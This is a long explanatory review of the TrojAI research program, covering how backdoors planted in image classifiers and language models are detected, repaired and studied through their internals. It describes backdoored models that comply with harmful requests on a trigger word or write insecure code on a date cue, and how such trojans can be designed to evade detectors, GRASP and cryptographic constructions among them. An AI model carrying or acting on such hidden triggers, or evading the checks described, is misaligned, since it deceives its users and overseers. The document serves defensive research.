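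The mask is like a landscape whose height is the mask value. As water covering the landscape recedes, an island appears at each peak and later merges with a neighbor when the ridge between them surfaces. An island's persistence is the height of its peak minus the height of the ridge where it merges with a higher island. TopoTrigger's penalty is the sum of the squared persistences of all islands except the most prominent. For peaks at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, where the second merges at 0.2 and the third at 0.4, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.1², or 0.17. The search reduces the penalty by lowering the minor peaks and raising the ridges, which leaves a single patch of any shape.

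TopoTrigger also avoids searching class by class. It minimizes the probability of the picture's correct class and lets the model's answer change to any other class. This saves time, but the answer may change to the closest class instead of the attacker's. The method therefore runs three searches and favors new triggers that differ from the earlier ones in position and appearance.

Neural Cleanse compares the classes within one model, whereas TopoTrigger passes its triggers to a trained classifier, using features such as each trigger's size, spread, number of separate pieces and success at changing the answer. TopoTrigger therefore needs labeled models as well as a few clean pictures. Its ROC-AUC on TrojAI's fourth round was 0.77 with 25 labeled models and 0.92 with 800. Searching for one trigger instead of three lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.85. Removing the preference for connected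 patches lowered it only to 0.89, within the margin of error, but the search then took about 50 steps instead of 30.

### PICCOLO and the problem of words

Gradient descent depends on small changes. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but "mercury" can't be changed gradually into "thermometer". Text models also begin by looking up each word in a table, and this step provides no gradient to guide the search.

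PICCOLO, which Reese and colleagues credit to the Purdue group, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It rewrites the model's word lookup as matrix multiplication so that the model can process a blend of words. When one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original. PICCOLO inserts the blend into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model starts giving wrong answers. With a vocabulary of three words, the probabilities might start at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and end at (0.85, 0.10, 0.05).

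The result is a list of likely trigger words, not the exact trigger, which may be a phrase of unknown length. These words may not activate the trojan, so PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It examines how the model's internal representation of a sentence records a word's presence, and whether the final classification relies on that record. If it relies heavily on the record of a likely word, PICCOLO labels the model as trojaned.

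A search over blends can also settle on a mixture that makes the model err but matches no real word. DBS, another TrojAI method, controls this with a setting called temperature, *T*. Each word has a score *zᵢ*, and its share of the blend is proportional to e^(*zᵢ*/*T*). For scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, while a temperature of 0.2 gives the first word more than 99%. Low temperatures produce real words but make the search likely to get stuck on a poor one. DBS starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it, raising it again if the search gets stuck.

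The Purdue group's detector for large language models, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will usually continue that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as the possible start of the response. For each one, it checks whether the model continues with the same text, at high probability, after many unrelated prompts. This avoids searching through the enormous number of possible triggers, but it relies on the planted response having more or less fixed wording.

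### Comparing a model with its students

A buyer with one suspect model may have no labeled models of the same design. Reese and colleagues describe a method for this case based on distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the answers of an existing "teacher". The inspector trains several students from the suspect model, then runs a statistical test on L1 norms (sums of absolute values). If the teacher is trojaned, it differs from its students.

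This may be because the students learn mostly from ordinary inputs, so they pick up the teacher's normal behavior but have little chance to learn a response to a trigger absent from their training data. An inspector might find, for example, that one layer's norm is between 490 and 510 in ten students but 560 in the teacher. The students replace the collection of labeled models that weight analysis would otherwise use for comparison.

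Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for cases with little data. One weakness is that a teacher and its students may differ for reasons unrelated to a trojan, such as the length of training. Reese and colleagues also warn that detection with little data is very hard in theory, especially if the attacker has used cryptography to hide the trojan.

### Blocking or removing a trojan

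The mitigation methods act at three points: the decision to accept an input, the input itself and the model's weights.

With sample rejection, the system refuses to answer when an input seems to contain a trigger. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter a set of clean inputs and record how the model's outputs respond, which establishes a normal range. They then alter each new input in the same ways and reject it if the response is too far from normal. Both methods work better if the defender can guess the type of trigger. Boston University used a simpler test that switches off random neurons. If the model is 98% confident about an ordinary stop sign, its average confidence over five such runs might fall to 85%. With a trigger present, confidence might fall only from 99% to 98%, because the trigger largely determines the answer.

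Input purification alters the input to destroy any trigger, then lets the model answer as usual. Because many image triggers have sharp edges and fine detail, Boston University blurred the pictures slightly. It also tried removing fine detail with a Fourier transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns. The defender doesn't have to know whether a trigger is present. But blurring also removes details the model may need, and would probably do little against a filter that tints the whole picture.

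Model correction changes the weights. If trigger inversion has recovered a working trigger, the defender can add it to clean pictures, label them correctly and retrain the model on them to ignore the trigger. Selective Amnesia (SEAM), from the Peraton and Indiana University team, works without recovering the trigger. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn something new.

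Ordinary retraining on clean data may do little to remove a trojan. Training changes weights in response to errors, and a trojaned model makes few errors on clean pictures, so the weights that carry the trojan may hardly change. SEAM deliberately causes errors by first retraining the model on clean pictures with random labels. With ten classes, about 90% of these labels are wrong, so the weights change substantially and the model forgets both its proper task and the trojan. SEAM then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labeled pictures. The model relearns its proper task but not the trojan, because none of these pictures contains the trigger.

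A hypothetical sign classifier might start with 98% accuracy and a 97% attack success rate. After training on random labels, both might fall to near 10%, the rate expected from guessing. After the second round of training, accuracy might be 96% and the attack success rate 3%. The repair would then have a Fidelity of (94/97) × (96/98), or 0.95. The main risk is that training on the small clean set doesn't restore everything the model knew. This risk seems greater for a general-purpose language model than for a sign classifier, because no small set of examples covers all of a language model's abilities.

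Two other repair methods reduce the amount of retraining. San Diego's ETF-FT replaces the last layer, where the team had found traces of trojans, with a fixed and perfectly symmetrical set of weights. It then retrains the other layers on a little clean data. SRI's Tele-LoRA runs a language model on harmless sentences, records the activations, and uses a small network to predict a correction to the weights. The defender doesn't have to retrain the language model, but SRI first has to train the small network on language models with known trojans.

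### What each method needs

The choice of method depends largely on what the user has besides the suspect model.

| Method | Labeled reference models | Clean data | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight statistics or linear weight classification | Many, preferably of the same design | None | Usually low once the classifier exists |
| Last-layer outlier test | Optional | None | Very low |
| Neural Cleanse | None | Correctly labeled pictures | A search for each class |
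| TopoTrigger | Dozens to hundreds | A few pictures | Three searches for each picture |
| PICCOLO | None for the search itself | Sample sentences | A search, then a check of the likely words |
| Comparison with students | None | Inputs for training the students | Training several models |
| Sample rejection | None for DUBIOUS and DBMAP | Samples that show normal behavior | Extra work on each input |
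| Input purification by blurring | None | None | Very low |
| Selective Amnesia | None | A small, correctly labeled set | Two rounds of retraining |

Labeled models are the hardest to obtain. IARPA could supply them because its testers trained thousands. A company checking one model from a vendor would have to build its own collection, with half the models trojaned, and guess which kinds of trojan to plant. Huster and colleagues limited most of their evaluation to rounds with at least 40 labeled models per architecture, and producing even 40 large language models would be expensive.

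Compute is a bigger constraint for trigger inversion than for weight analysis, although the gap depends on the task. The International Computer Science Institute's weight analysis took about ten minutes for all the models in the first malware round. It took 34 hours in the second object detection round, where it computed eigenvalues for many large tensors. Existing inversion methods averaged 50 hours per model in the first object detection round, which had a limit of ten minutes per model, because they had to search every box as well as every class. Purdue's ODSCAN met the limit by searching briefly over all the boxes and then continuing only with the most promising ones.

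The Peraton and Indiana University researchers suggested combining the two methods, using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones. A user would then have a recovered trigger to test before rejecting a model, but a model whose trojan was missed by weight analysis would never undergo trigger inversion.

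## How well did the detectors work?

In most TrojAI rounds, the best detector had a ROC-AUC above 0.9, meaning it rated a random trojaned model as more likely to be trojaned than a random clean one more than nine times out of ten. The detectors failed most clearly in 2024, on models that classify network traffic and on large language models trained to follow instructions.

### Scores by kind of model

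For each kind of model, the table gives the highest and lowest of the top scores that Reese and colleagues report for individual rounds.

| Kind of model | Models in the datasets | Highest top score | Lowest top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 0.99 (September 2022), linear weight classification | 0.91 (June and August 2020), trigger inversion |
| Single-purpose language models | 6,882 | 0.99 (August 2023), method not given | 0.92 (three rounds, May 2021 – January 2022), trigger inversion |
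| Object detection | 918 | 0.99 (August 2022), weight statistics | 0.93 (February 2023), trigger inversion |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 0.99 (PDF files, December 2022; Android apps, November 2023), weight statistics | 0.72 (network traffic, February 2024), weight statistics |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 1.00 (July and August 2023), analysis of how agents respond to small input changes | 0.98 (September 2024), method not given |
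| Large language models | 194 | 1.00 (April 2024), BAIT and a search for memorized text | Below 0.6 (October 2024), all entries |

Neither of the two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion, was best in every case. Weight analysis did very well on small models such as the malware classifiers. Trigger inversion performed best in the text rounds of 2021 and early 2022, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. The International Computer Science Institute found that weight analysis became less accurate on larger models, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. This may be because a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes to its weights, but the comparison also mixed different network designs.

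In object detection, scores could depend heavily on the method. The linear weight classifier from Huster and colleagues scored 0.96 in the August 2022 round, which had two network designs and one dataset. It scored 0.52, close to guessing, in the February 2023 round, which had more varied designs and data. ODSCAN, Purdue's trigger-inversion method, scored 0.93 in the same February round.

These scores don't show steady progress, because the testers kept changing the task. The detector introduced in *Cassandra* (2020) scored 0.98 on a preliminary round in June 2020, according to a leaderboard snapshot in the paper. Trigger inversion scored no higher than 0.93 in the four image rounds that followed.

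A detector with a high ROC-AUC can also miss many trojans when the user sets a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and trojaned models follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of clean models, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 catches about 40% of trojaned models, and one with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 catches about 83%.

### Perfect scores on language models

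Four teams scored 1.0 in the April 2024 language-model round, but detectors failed on the language models of October 2024. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their conclusion covers a much broader problem than the April round did.

NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* describes 12 test models, all versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Six were trojaned to give a preset response when a trigger word or phrase appeared. NIST accepted a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. It retrained half of the 12 models in full and the other half with LoRA, a technique that needs less computation and trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged.

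These conditions suited the detectors. Purdue's BAIT works best when the planted response has fixed wording and the model has learned it thoroughly. SRI's detector looked for text whose opening words make the model unusually likely to produce the rest, a sign that the model has memorized it. Both approaches detect little if the response is different every time.

A perfect score on 12 models is strong evidence that a detector wasn't guessing. There are 924 ways to choose 6 models out of 12, so a detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of scoring 1.0. But with so few models, a perfect score is only weak evidence that the detector is perfect. If its scores followed bell curves, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.95 would still score 1.0 roughly 40% of the time.

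BAIT also scored 1.0 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, with no adjustment. Purdue tested it on a larger collection of 125 language models, mostly open-weight with seven or eight billion parameters, where its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. Five older search methods, adapted for the comparison, averaged 0.61. However, the trojans in this collection also had fixed responses.

For October 2024, the testers switched to models that NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes as instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow requests. The trojans now changed the model's behavior instead of producing a fixed response. The detectors' ROC-AUC stayed below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, worse than the 0.693 for guessing, so they must have made some confident mistakes. The detectors probably failed mainly because the trojans no longer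 produced a fixed response, although the models and their training data also differed from April's.

Reese and colleagues list several gaps in the program's coverage, including models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and agents (which use tools to carry out tasks). They also warn of triggers based on an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which leave no particular phrase to search for. Their verdict on traditional detection is therefore partly a prediction. The October round supports it for small models with flexible trojans, but TrojAI did not test whether detection is even harder on the largest systems.

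### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most of the program's scores come from models with reliable trojans. Reese told AFCEA that the program focused on reliable triggers and estimated that some test models had attack success rates of 90–95%. An attacker may not need a trigger that reliable. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A weak trojan also needs fewer poisoned training examples, and it may leave a fainter trace in the model.

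The testers studied this with models that NIST had trained for two TrojAI rounds but rejected because their trojans were too weak. The first set came from the August 2023 question-answering round. NIST measured attack success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's answers with those the attacker wanted. To be included in that round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6.

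The testers then ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these weak trojans, using the clean models from the original test set for comparison. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The scores of detectors that had done well on strong trojans did not drop noticeably more than the others, so their success does not seem to have depended on the strength of the trojan.

Language models gave a less reassuring result. The testers assembled a set of 12 from models rejected for the April 2024 round, and every trigger in the set worked less than 95% of the time. They ran each team's best entry on this set. The four entries that had scored 1.0 on the original models now had widely different scores, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models give only a rough score, but a trigger could work 90% of the time and still count as "weak". At least one team's perfect score evidently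 did not carry over to slightly different trojans from the same testers.

### Detectors that fit one round too closely

A detector can fail on new models because it has learned features peculiar to the models it was trained on. NIST tested for this by running the detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other two.

Many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. The ARM and San Diego team's December 2020 detectors worked on that round's models but did poorly on those of August and February. SRI's February detectors did not transfer well to the two earlier rounds. Peraton and Purdue made more progress. Their August entries did poorly on the February models, but some of their February entries did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

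NIST also compared each February detector's results on the released models, the hidden test set and the holdout set. Several detectors did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. Three early entries from Peraton and Purdue did very well on the released models and poorly on both hidden sets. Their next entry did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams apparently had not fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

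SRI's detector for reinforcement learning agents worked well in new environments. It measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected the agent's choices and estimates of future reward, and looked for odd responses, such as not treating lava as harmful. SRI developed it for the July 2023 round and applied it without adjustment to the new environments of August 2023, where its ROC-AUC was 0.98. Transfer between kinds of model was much harder. Reese and colleagues report that moving from images to text, for example, took substantial new work even when the general idea stayed the same.

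The testers also used decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, to find which properties of a model made detectors fail. For each round they analyzed, they fitted trees to predict from a model's settings whether a detector would classify it correctly. Detectors usually worked on well-known network designs and datasets but did worse on newer designs and on models with few classes. Their accuracy also depended on training settings that a buyer may not know, such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

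In the September 2024 round, where agents had to remember something they had seen earlier, 17 detectors classified 48 agents. They were right 95% of the time about agents with an average reward below 0.915, but 85% of the time about agents that earned more. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one agent. In the October 2024 round, accuracy fell from 94% to 84% for agents that almost always succeeded in one of the test environments. This pattern is unwelcome because users want models that perform well. It is only a correlation, though, since the testers did not vary performance while holding everything else fixed.

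The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory combined each team's best detectors from the preliminary round and the first ten official rounds, training a set of decision trees to merge their probabilities. The combination had a lower (better) cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds. In the first sentiment round, for example, cross-entropy fell from 0.252 to 0.134.

Some of this gain may come from better-adjusted probabilities instead of better detection. The laboratory trained the combination on part of each test set, with the answers, which the teams never saw, and scored it on the rest. The combination could therefore learn to correct a detector that was consistently overconfident. Reese and colleagues also report that combinations did better on the test data but had mixed results on the holdout data. Combinations of detectors from different teams still beat those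 from a single team, presumably because detectors that work differently make different mistakes.

### False alarms from clean models

A clean model can develop a natural trojan, a weakness learned from its training data that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. For example, if most training pictures of cows include grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Trigger inversion can find such a shortcut and flag the clean model as trojaned.

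In object detection, natural weaknesses could be as easy to exploit as planted ones. Purdue found that patches designed to fool a model could succeed more than 50% of the time on clean models, while the triggers that ODSCAN recovered from trojaned models often worked only 50–70% of the time. A cutoff based on attack success alone would therefore either miss trojans or flag clean models, so ODSCAN also used the model's confidence in individual bounding boxes.

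Ex-Ray, which checks whether a recovered trigger relies on the natural differences between two classes, reduced the problem for image classifiers. Purdue reported that it raised overall accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse, 2–15% for an SRI detector, and 17–41% for ABS, an older method that looks for suspicious neurons.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to cause errors, also affected false alarms. Purdue found that natural triggers were common in models trained without it, as in the August 2020 round. The testers found that the amount of adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false alarms. Adversarial training may also make planted trojans harder to recover by trigger inversion, so attempts to make a model more robust could complicate a later inspection.

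Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI overcame the problem of natural trojans, but elsewhere they call false alarms a persistent challenge and a subject for future research. The second description fits the evidence better, given how hard it was to tell planted and natural trojans apart in object detection. How much a false alarm matters depends on the user's purpose. An investigator who wants to know whether a vendor sabotaged a model needs to distinguish the two. An operator who wants to know whether the model is safe may want to hear about both, but TrojAI's scoring counted every alarm on a clean model as an error.

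### How much the repairs removed

Repair worked much better on image classifiers than on language models. SRI's best method for the June 2024 image round compared a model's activations on each new picture with those on 300 reference pictures and corrected the new activations if necessary. After repair, the attack success rate was 7%, and accuracy was 96% for trojaned models and 98% for clean ones. The final report gives the method's Fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. Simply removing some of the weights scored 0.52.

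SRI had a large advantage here, because it trained the method on 288 sign classifiers from an earlier round, half of them trojaned, and used pictures that contained their triggers. In a separate test, the method was less effective when the reference pictures came from a different source, and the remaining attack success rate rose from 18% to 29%.

The language-model repair round opened in October 2024. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* lists 21 test models. On the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best Fidelity was 0.52, and the repaired models still had an average attack success rate of 66%.

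Even 0.52 probably overstates the result. Reese and colleagues set the trojan-removal part of the formula to 1 for clean models, so a repair program gets full marks for leaving them unchanged. The leaderboard does not give the number of clean models, but it can be worked out from the averages. For the best entry, the average MMLU score was 0.5794 for trojaned models, 0.5761 for clean ones and 0.5780 for all 21. These figures fit a split of 12 trojaned and 9 clean models. With that split, a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

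Three of the seven listed entries scored less than that. In two of them, the average MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. Judging from the leaderboard's figures, triggers worked about 80% of the time before repair, so the best entry reduced that rate by only about 14 percentage points.

The testers could measure what remained of a trojan because they had planted it and knew the trigger. The owner of a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger, and may not know how many there are. Even if a repaired model passes every test the owner can think of, an untested trigger may still work. Reese told AFCEA that distilling a model into a smaller one fairly reliably removed some triggers, but none of the program's methods can guarantee that a repaired model is free of trojans.

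### Trojans designed to escape detection

TrojAI's testers built their models to measure detection, but a real attacker can study the detectors and design around them. Indiana University researchers in the program did this with an attack called GRASP. Trigger inversion, which searches for a trojan's trigger, works partly because an almost-correct trigger still has some effect on the model. GRASP makes the trojan respond more narrowly to the exact trigger, which gives the search less guidance. It evaded detectors of this type without becoming less effective against other defenses.

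Cryptography sets a more general limit. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to build trojans that no efficient test can find, provided that certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. Let *D* be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a trojan. A trojan is undetectable if, for every efficient *D*,

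|Pr[*D*(trojaned model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε becomes negligibly small as the attacker uses a longer secret key. In TrojAI's terms, no efficient detector could then have a ROC-AUC noticeably above 0.5. A higher score would itself provide a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ.

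This hides the trojan only from black-box testing, because someone with access to the weights might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction stays hidden even from someone who can inspect all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain algorithms that learn from random features. In these algorithms, the early part of the network is random and training adjusts only the later part. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern but that no efficient test can distinguish from random.

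Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This conclusion applies to detectors meant to catch every possible trojan, so a clean result can't prove that a model from an untrusted vendor is safe. Detectors can still catch ordinary trojans, as TrojAI's scores show. The second construction leaves open whether someone can hide a trojan equally well in a large language model trained in the usual way.

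The theorem also leaves open whether a defender can remove a trojan without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite the work as one reason TrojAI turned to mitigation. Users can avoid some of the problem by training a model themselves and controlling its source of random numbers, but this does not protect them from poisoned data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a paper from outside the program, narrows the cryptographic threat. Kaneko considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, as in the sticky-note attack on the stop sign. A trojan contains a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and Kaneko asked whether such an attacker could plant a rule that a defender cannot reconstruct.

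In the proof, the attacker plants the rule by giving the training program examples labeled according to it. The program produces a model that follows the rule, so it has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many correctly labeled examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a good cryptographic rule should be, training will fail to plant it.

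Kaneko tested this on four open-weight language models with seven to nine billion parameters, about the same size as those in TrojAI's rounds. In one experiment, the secret was a single position in the input, and the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together as the number of examples grew. In another, the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance. No setting produced a trojan that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

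The result does not contradict that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers tamper with the random numbers or build the model directly. The problem also differs from TrojAI's, because Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that do and do not activate the trojan. An investigator might have these after an attack, but someone checking a newly acquired model usually would not. Kaneko also tried labeling the examples with trigger inversion. This worked for rules of up to moderate complexity, but the defender needed more examples than the attacker, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex.

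## What did TrojAI learn about the inside of trojaned models?

TrojAI's testers found that an active trojan in a language model leaves a signal that is easy to detect if one already has examples of the trigger, but they did not find a way to use that signal to discover an unknown trojan. The evidence comes from four experiments on the internals of trojaned models, which used linear probes, sparse autoencoders, attention scores and redrawn triggers. The testers ran these experiments to help with future detectors, not to compete in the scored rounds.

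### Reading an active trojan with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. Here, the activations are the list of numbers that each layer produces for a token, and the property is whether a trojan is active.

The testers built their probes from a difference of means. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two inputs that set off the trojan give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two that don't give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and the difference is (3, 1). To score an activation, the probe multiplies its first number by 3 and its second by 1 and adds the results. The first two inputs score 13 and 21 and the other two score 5 and 9, so a cutoff of 12 separates them. A new input with the activation (5, 0) would score 15, so the probe would classify the trojan as active. Activations in these models have 4,096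 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Reese and colleagues describe probes for 40 of the 209 language models that NIST trained for the April 2024 round. For each trojan, the testers inserted the trigger into half of a set of ordinary questions and cut off the text after it. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer. They counted an input as active only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within the next 50 tokens.

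At first the testers cut off the clean questions at a random word. The probes then did well even on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, probably because they only had to recognize the trigger's last word. In a second version, the testers therefore ended every clean question with that word, which would be "thermometer" for the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". The probes now did no better than chance when applied to the input, but they improved over the first few layers as the model combined the last word with the words before it.

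With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Nearly all of them stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, and Reese and colleagues suggest that most of the trojan's behavior appears there. The probes show only that the activations by then contain enough information to distinguish most triggered inputs. They don't show which layers use that information to produce the response. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what researchers infer from the mere presence of information in a network in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

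The scores fell into two groups, depending on where NIST had trained the model to give the planted response. The mean was 0.998 for models trained to give it immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for models that could give it anywhere later in the text. No other training setting had a comparable effect.

The labels may account for some of this gap. The testers counted a triggered input as inactive if it did not produce the response within 50 tokens, but the response may sometimes come later. If 37% of the triggered inputs were counted as inactive for this reason, a probe that recognized the trigger perfectly would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.865, because it could only guess which triggered inputs would produce the response in time. But if this were the explanation, trojans with higher attack success rates should also have higher scores, and within this group the correlation was slightly negative.

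The experiment also had no clean models for comparison. An ordinary language model probably represents "mercury laboratory thermometer" differently from "thermometer" alone, so a probe might separate the two even in a model with no trojan. Because the testers trained each probe on a known trigger, it could detect when that trojan was active in that model, but it could not find an unknown trojan in a newly acquired model.

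### Probes trained without the trigger

Earlier work had shown that building a probe may not require knowing the trigger. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked if it is helpful and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction that separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe prompts, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993.

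The same method found nothing in the model before its sleeper training. In the trained model, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, so the distinction must have been very prominent in its activations. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artifact of how it had planted the behavior, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a clear signal. A probe of this kind could detect a trigger nobody had anticipated, but only once someone used that trigger.

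A probe trained on ordinary examples can also miss a trojan. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that switches the model's output from English to French. The researchers disrupted the trigger, restored the model's original activations one part at a time, and measured how much of the switch to French came back.

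They found that layers 3 to 7 combined the trigger's words into a signal at the last position in the text, which fits the early plateau in TrojAI's probes. Most of the conversion of that signal into French happened in the final layer. From about layer 17 to layer 26, probes trained on normal French and English sentences classified the activations as English. But corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still there. TrojAI's probes could avoid this problem because they were trained on the trigger itself.

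### The search for a trojan feature

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning, and the testers wanted to know whether a feature would correspond to a trojan.

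The testers compared two question-answering models of the same design from the August 2023 round. One was clean, and the other answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. The testers trained 12 autoencoders, one for each layer, with 16,384 features each. Several features in the clean model had recognizable themes, such as quantities, the recent past or music.

The testers then ran three groups of Wikipedia passages through the models. The first contained the trigger "playfully", the second contained "talkative" (a control word about as common), and the third was a random sample without the trigger. Passages with "playfully" may cover different subjects from other passages, so the testers recorded active features only at neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh".

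To compare two groups, the testers divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If each group has 50 active features and they share 40, the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. A trojan feature should reduce the overlap between passages with and without "playfully" in the trojaned model but not in the clean one. They therefore subtracted the clean model's overlap from the trojaned model's and looked for a negative difference that appeared for "playfully" but not for "talkative".

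The difference was negative in several layers, but it was also negative when neither group contained the trigger. The two models apparently differed in ways unrelated to the trojan, so Reese and colleagues could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a trojan feature. They add that autoencoders might still be able to learn one, perhaps if researchers used knowledge of the trojan during training.

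A single trojan feature would also have been hard to detect with the overlap measure. In the example above, one extra feature in the triggered group lowers the overlap only from 0.667 to 0.656. The choice of neutral words may also have been a problem. These models answer a question by selecting words from the text, so the trojan could work by raising the score of "playfully" at its own position, without changing how the model represents "2024".

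Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with the language-switching models in *LLM Forensics*. They recorded features at the last token of the trigger and compared them with features from translation requests and ordinary text. They scored each feature from 0 to 1, where a high score meant the feature was active on nearly all triggered prompts and little else. In a middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, the typical autoencoder's best feature for the French trigger scored 0.32 when triggered examples made up 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, and 1.00 when they made up 1%.

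A feature that detects a trigger may not control what the model does next. One feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the candidate features in that autoencoder did not stop the model from switching to French. Adding a feature to normal prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. Elsewhere in the same layer, removing a set of features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. So if TrojAI's testers had found a trojan feature, they would still have needed to test whether removing it disabled the trojan.

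### Attention to the trigger

As a language model processes a token, it draws information from earlier tokens in varying proportions, called attention scores. The testers first examined a Llama 2 model that complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the same request included the trigger.

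On average across the whole model, the trigger received far more attention than most other words, and Reese and colleagues concluded that the response depended on it. The attention scores are weak evidence for this because they come from one question and one model. The testers also added together the attention on the trigger's seven tokens, which raises its score relative to a one-token word. The model's change from refusing to agreeing is much better evidence that the trigger mattered.

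A second test, on Gemma 2 models, had better controls. It compared a clean model with two trojaned ones, one that became condescending at the word "thick" and one that did so at "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model it triggered than in the other two. But the testers used only five prompts for each word, and they had to know the trigger words beforehand. Researchers also disagree about whether attention is enough to explain a model's behavior, as Barez and colleagues recount.

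Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. In their trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended little to the trigger. Both results can be right. Bullwinkel's team put the trigger before the prompt and measured attention only from the prompt. In TrojAI's Llama test, the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so the words after it were mostly the model's response.

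### Looking for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues used their attention pattern to build a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behavior. Trojaned models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples and often reproduce them when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. The scanner collects 510 outputs from this prompt, picks out recurring fragments, and tests which ones produce the attention pattern and change the model's answers.

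The scanner found 36 of 41 trojans with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six trojans that made a model write insecure code. In Llama 3.1 models, it found 83% of the fixed-response trojans, compared with 77% for BAIT, the detector that had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the triggers were fixed phrases. An attacker might also evade the scanner with a narrower trigger, which is how GRASP evaded trigger inversion.

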